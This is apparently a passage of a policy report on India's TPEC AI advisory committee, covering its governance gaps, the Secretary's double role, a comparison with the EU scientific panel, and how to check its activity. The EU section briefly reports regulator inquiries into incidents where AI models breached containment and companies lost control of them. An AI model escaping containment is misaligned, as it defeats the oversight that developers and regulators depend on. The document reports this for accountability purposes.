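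The MPs had studied the subject for about a year. Their chair, the opposition politician Shashi Tharoor, said in November 2025 that they had taken up technology diplomacy, including AI and outer space, and wanted to hear from many witnesses (Asianet Newsable's *India's tech diplomacy in focus ahead of next year's AI Summit*). On 2 February 2026 they heard from the MEA, MeitY and NASSCOM (PRS India's *External Affairs*). The gap extends beyond technology. In an earlier report on the MEA's budget, the MPs noted that the ministry had admitted having no single formal document setting out India's foreign policy, ThePrint reported.

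Diplomats may, with some reason, prefer not to publish a strategy. India works with both BRICS and Pax Silica, and partners in each would look in the document for signs that India favours the other. The MPs' request for a public strategy is still reasonable, because such a strategy can state aims, such as reliable access to advanced models, without revealing what India would concede to get them.

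The missing strategy makes the expert committee's "inputs" hard to define. An adviser asked about the Bridgetown proposals would have to work out from speeches and declarations whether India cares most about access to foreign models, freedom for its own companies or leadership among developing countries. The advice depends on the answer, because India might accept intrusive inspections in exchange for access if that came first, but would resist them if its companies' freedom did. Six part-time experts should not make that choice, but without written priorities they may do so by default.

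A new coordination body could help if it brought together the MEA, MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, all of which now conduct some technology diplomacy. But it would overlap with the Group, which is already tasked with developing India's position on AI governance. Unless the government made clear which of the two set policy, the committee could end up advising one while the other made the decisions. For AI alone, giving the MEA a seat on the Group would be simpler, and MeitY could do this by memorandum without waiting for the wider strategy.

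## Judging the committee's independence and record

MeitY's order creating the committee lists six members and six tasks but no working rules. It does not cover terms of office, how often the committee meets, a quorum, a budget, a secretariat, declarations of interest, or whether dissent is recorded and advice published, and it does not require the Group to respond. The members may have agreed on procedures at a first meeting, or the ministry may have written some in an internal note, but there is no public sign of either.

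### What the missing rules would do

A fixed term protects members who give unwelcome advice, because the government cannot easily drop them before the term ends. Ravindran and Moona have no fixed term, so MeitY could issue a new memorandum replacing either one at any time. A fixed term also makes a ministry reconsider the membership every few years, which is useful in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

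A required number of meetings keeps a committee going when its chair is busy, as the head of a large ministry usually is. Without a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, the Secretary and a single trade association's representative could meet and call their conclusion the committee's view. A quorum of four, including at least one academic, would prevent this.

A secretariat is the staff who prepare a committee's papers, keep its minutes and follow up on its recommendations. With a budget, the TPEC could pay for work its members cannot do themselves, such as a labour lawyer's study of hiring tools or a laboratory's tests of a new model in Tamil and Bengali. MeitY's officials can presumably handle the paperwork, but then the ministry chooses what the members read.

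A declaration of interest lists a member's employers, clients, grants and investments. It lets the other members take a conflict into account but does not remove it, and a good rule also states when a member must leave the room. The three industry seats are the obvious reason to require declarations, but academics can also have company grants and outside appointments, such as Ravindran's place on the United Nations panel.

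When a committee records dissent, ministers can see how much agreement lies behind its advice. The Hindu reported that Nasscom, a member of a government committee on AI and copyright, dissented when the committee proposed a licensing model for AI companies. Anyone reading about the proposal could therefore learn that the software industry opposed it. Without a record of dissent, a split between the TPEC's industry representatives and its academics could end in a vague compromise that the Group might mistake for a consensus.

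Publishing the committee's advice lets outsiders find mistakes in it and judge whether the government followed it. But members may speak less freely, and a paper on weaknesses in the payment system or on India's negotiating position would help attackers or rival negotiators. A common compromise is to publish after a delay, with the sensitive parts removed.

The Group has no obligation to respond to the TPEC's advice. Such an obligation would require it to answer the advice but not to accept it. Britain's Climate Change Act, for instance, requires the government to reply in Parliament to its climate advisers' progress reports. Indian ministries are already expected to reply within three months to the recommendations of Parliament's standing committees.

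Declarations of interest and a record of dissent would probably achieve the most for the least effort. They need no staff or money and can stay confidential where necessary. They would show who stands to gain from the committee's advice and who disagreed with it, which is what the Group most needs to know given the committee's membership.

### The Secretary's double role

Under the two orders from MeitY, its Secretary chairs the committee and convenes the Group. The same official therefore leads the discussion that produces the advice and helps arrange the meeting where the Group receives it.

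The main advantage of having the Secretary as chair is speed. If the members conclude that a new model can break into a common type of banking software, he can tell the minister that afternoon, put the matter on the Group's agenda, and ask CERT-In, which is part of his ministry, to start checking government systems. An outside chair would have to write to the ministry and wait. The Secretary also knows which decisions ministers are about to take, so he can steer the members towards questions that someone in government needs answered. Many expert reports go unread because no senior official has a stake in them, but that is less likely here.

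The disadvantage is that criticism reaches the Group only through the Secretary, whom it may embarrass. Suppose instead that the members conclude that CERT-In, for which he is responsible, has too few staff to protect government systems from AI-assisted attacks. He could leave the subject off the committee's agenda, soften the conclusion, or mention it to the Group in one sentence at the end of a long meeting. He might do so in good faith, believing that he is already fixing the problem and that ministers don't need to hear about it. The Group's other members would not know what they had missed, because none of them sits on the committee.

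Some members may also hold back criticism in front of him. The trade associations regularly ask his ministry for favourable rules and incentives, which makes it awkward for them to tell him that his policy is failing.

The filter would affect academics more than industry. NASSCOM can take a rejected argument straight to the minister, since trade associations meet ministers as a large part of their work. Academics have fewer ways to bypass the chair, although they can write articles and give interviews. The double role may therefore give industry even more influence on a committee where it already holds half the seats.

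On balance, the arrangement suits emergencies but is a poor way to review the ministry's own work. MeitY could keep most of the speed and remove much of the risk by sending the committee's written advice to every member of the Group at the same time. The Principal Scientific Adviser would be an especially useful reader because he has the technical background to question the advice and does not work for MeitY. Appointing an academic as chair, with the Secretary as an ordinary member, would reduce the risk further, but an outsider might struggle to get answers from the ministry's officials.

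### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union has an expert panel with much fuller rules. It advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing regulation on establishment of a scientific panel*, both from that time, describe the rules for selecting experts and keeping them independent. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

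| | TPEC | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Office memorandum | Article 68 of the AI Act, with a detailed regulation |
| Size | Six | Up to 60 |
| Selection | MeitY named two academics and three associations | Open call for applicants, then appointment by the Commission |
| Term | None set | Two years, renewable |
| Ties to AI companies | No restriction | No job or contract with an AI provider during the term |
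| Declarations of interest | None required | Required and public |
| Formal powers | None | Can issue "qualified alerts" to the AI Office |
| Meetings | None announced | Announced, with a summary of the agenda |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists qualified alerts among the panel's main contributions to enforcement. An alert is a reasoned warning that a general-purpose model may pose a concrete risk across the EU, or that it has become powerful enough to fall under the act's stricter duties. The AI Office decides what to do about it, but it can use its legal powers to demand information from the developer and can ask for a fine if the company does not comply.

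The panel has already helped with such demands. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October 2026. The requests concerned recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Indian officials had put questions to Anthropic about Mythos in April, but they had no Indian AI law to back them.

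The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, in Brussels on 23 November. In the morning the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and explained where it needed scientific help. In the afternoon the experts discussed what to work on first in areas including model evaluations, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

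The comparison is partly unfair to the TPEC. The European panel helps to enforce a statute against particular companies, so a member with a contract from one of them would have a direct conflict of interest. The TPEC advises on general policy, where conflicts are less direct and companies' practical knowledge is more useful. The EU also wanted outside interests represented, but it put them in a separate Advisory Forum, appointed by the Commission on the same day, with places for companies, civil society and academics. MeitY combined expertise and representation in one six-member body, where industry is the only outside interest represented.

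The European panel has not achieved much more, either. Almost six months after its appointment, it was still defining its first projects, and the Commission's account of the November meeting lists the topics but not the experts' conclusions. The difference is that anyone can find out when the panel met and what it discussed. With a second memorandum, MeitY could match that openness, set terms and require declarations. Only the power to trigger legal demands on companies would need an act of Parliament.

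### What is public about the committee's work

As of early December 2026, no announcement of a TPEC meeting is readily available, nor are any minutes, papers or recommendations in the committee's name. Official sources, such as News On AIR and *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* from NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division, mostly repeat the founding announcement. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported in the weeks after the founding that the ministry had not announced the committee's first meetings or priorities.

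In August Nadkarni listed the committee among India's AI institutions but reported no work by it. Her column includes detailed figures that the government released in late July on other parts of its AI programme, covering 686 fellowships, 27 data labs and 9.3 million hours of processor time.

In parliamentary answers from the same month, the government credited other bodies. In a 27 July answer on AI in financial regulation, reproduced by TaxGuru (2026), the finance ministry listed measures against AI risks, including a CERT-In advisory of 26 April on cyber threats from frontier AI, a CERT-In blueprint on AI-assisted attacks, and regular meetings between the Indian Banks' Association and its members. Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function* quoted Jitin Prasada's reply on chatbots, which dealt with the kind of legal gap the committee is supposed to study but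 did not mention the committee.

Ravindran and Krishnan have spoken in public since April, but in other roles. The Mint article from April is still the only report of actual committee work.

This silence is hard to interpret. A committee that advises ministers can have good reasons to work in private, especially on security flaws and negotiations. Newspapers could also have missed a meeting that was mentioned on the ministry's website or in a professor's lecture. The officials who spoke to Mint talked as if discussions had begun, so the committee probably did some work in its first weeks.

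But MeitY publicises some of its advisory meetings. Digital India published an account of a meeting of the ministry's Consultative Committee, a group of MPs, on AI, emerging technology and electronics manufacturing. The account named Prasada and Krishnan among those present. The ministry could have published as much about the TPEC without revealing any advice. Its silence is therefore fairly good evidence that the committee has had no prominent public role, but weak evidence about what it has done in private.

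### A stalled committee on copyright

The government's committee on AI and copyright shows how an advisory process can stall. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade created it on 28 April 2025, also by office memorandum. According to Storyboard18's *Govt sets up panel on AI and Copyright*, the department asked the committee to identify the legal problems, assess whether the Copyright Act was adequate, recommend any amendments, and produce a working paper.

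Sharma (2025), in *Ahead of first meet, key member seeks removal*, reported that before the committee's first meeting, a member complained of being added without consultation and asked the department to find someone with AI expertise instead. A ministry can avoid this by asking people before appointing them, but being named in an order does not guarantee that a member is willing to serve.

The committee published its first paper on 8 December 2025. The paper proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train AI on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, while a central body collected royalties for the owners. A senior official said a second paper, on whether AI-generated content can have copyright, would follow in about two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*.

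The committee's second paper was due in February, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had yet to prepare it. The cause is unclear, but the first paper may have taken more of the members' time than they expected. Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) reported that the department had extended the period for comments on the first paper, so responses were still arriving in the month when the second was due. The Delhi High Court's July ruling in the OpenAI case gave the members another problem by weakening the argument that developers needed a licence at all.

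Outsiders could see this delay because the department had asked for a paper and an official had given a date. For the same reason, they could see that MeitY's consultation paper on AI regulation was late. The TPEC has no deadline, and MeitY never asked it to publish anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is late. By 6 December 2026, it had existed about two weeks longer than the copyright committee had when that committee published its first paper, but this does not mean the TPEC is behind. However, a committee without deadlines can also stop working without anyone outside noticing.

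### How to tell whether the committee is working

A reader could look for these signs, which run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest:

- **MeitY names the three industry representatives.** The names could appear on the ministry's website, in a parliamentary answer or in a reply to an information request.
- **The members meet regularly.** Dates and attendance lists would settle this, and would also show whether the academics were present.
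- **The committee gives advice in writing.** Even where the contents are secret, the ministry could release the titles and dates of papers.
- **The Group deals with the advice.** Its minutes should record a decision on each recommendation, including a decision to do nothing.
- **The advice affects policy.** The consultation paper on AI regulation, when it appears, may credit the committee or address gaps that the members identified.
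- **The committee sometimes disagrees with the ministry or with industry.** A recorded dissent, or a recommendation that the trade associations opposed in public, would be the best evidence of independence.

MPs can ask about most of these. In *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, Ravindran's own centre, CeRAI, counted roughly 80 to 100 AI-related questions in the two houses during the winter session of 2024 and described such questions as a way of holding the government to account. Ministers tend to answer general questions about AI policy with a list of schemes, so it would be more useful to ask how many times the TPEC has met since April 2026, on what dates, and who represented each association. If a minister promises to supply the information later, Parliament's committees on government assurances can follow up.

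Parliament's IT committee could go further by questioning the Secretary in person. Its last AI report came too early to cover the TPEC, but the committee will have another chance in 2026–27. Rediff's *India's IT Committee To Review AI Safety, Deepfakes, Cybersecurity, Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026) lists AI safety controls and guardrails among the 17 subjects it plans to review that year.

Citizens can request the committee's papers under the Right to Information Act of 2005, which in principle covers them because its definition of information includes opinions and advice. A request to a central ministry costs ten rupees, and the ministry normally has 30 days to reply. The act also requires public authorities to publish a list of their advisory committees and to state whether the public can attend the meetings or see the minutes. Citizens can check for free whether MeitY's list includes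 the TPEC.

A request should ask for specific records, such as meeting notices, attendance lists and minutes, and cite the file number on the founding order, ET/9/2023-ET. The act covers existing records, so officials do not have to answer a question like "Is the committee effective?" MeitY could refuse to release papers that would harm security, foreign relations or commercial confidence, and a 2025 amendment that widened the exemption for personal information might give it grounds to withhold the representatives' names. Withholding the dates of meetings would be hard to justify. A refusal to release the minutes would imply that they exist. If the ministry replied that it held no minutes, notices or papers, that would be much stronger evidence of inactivity than the lack of press coverage.
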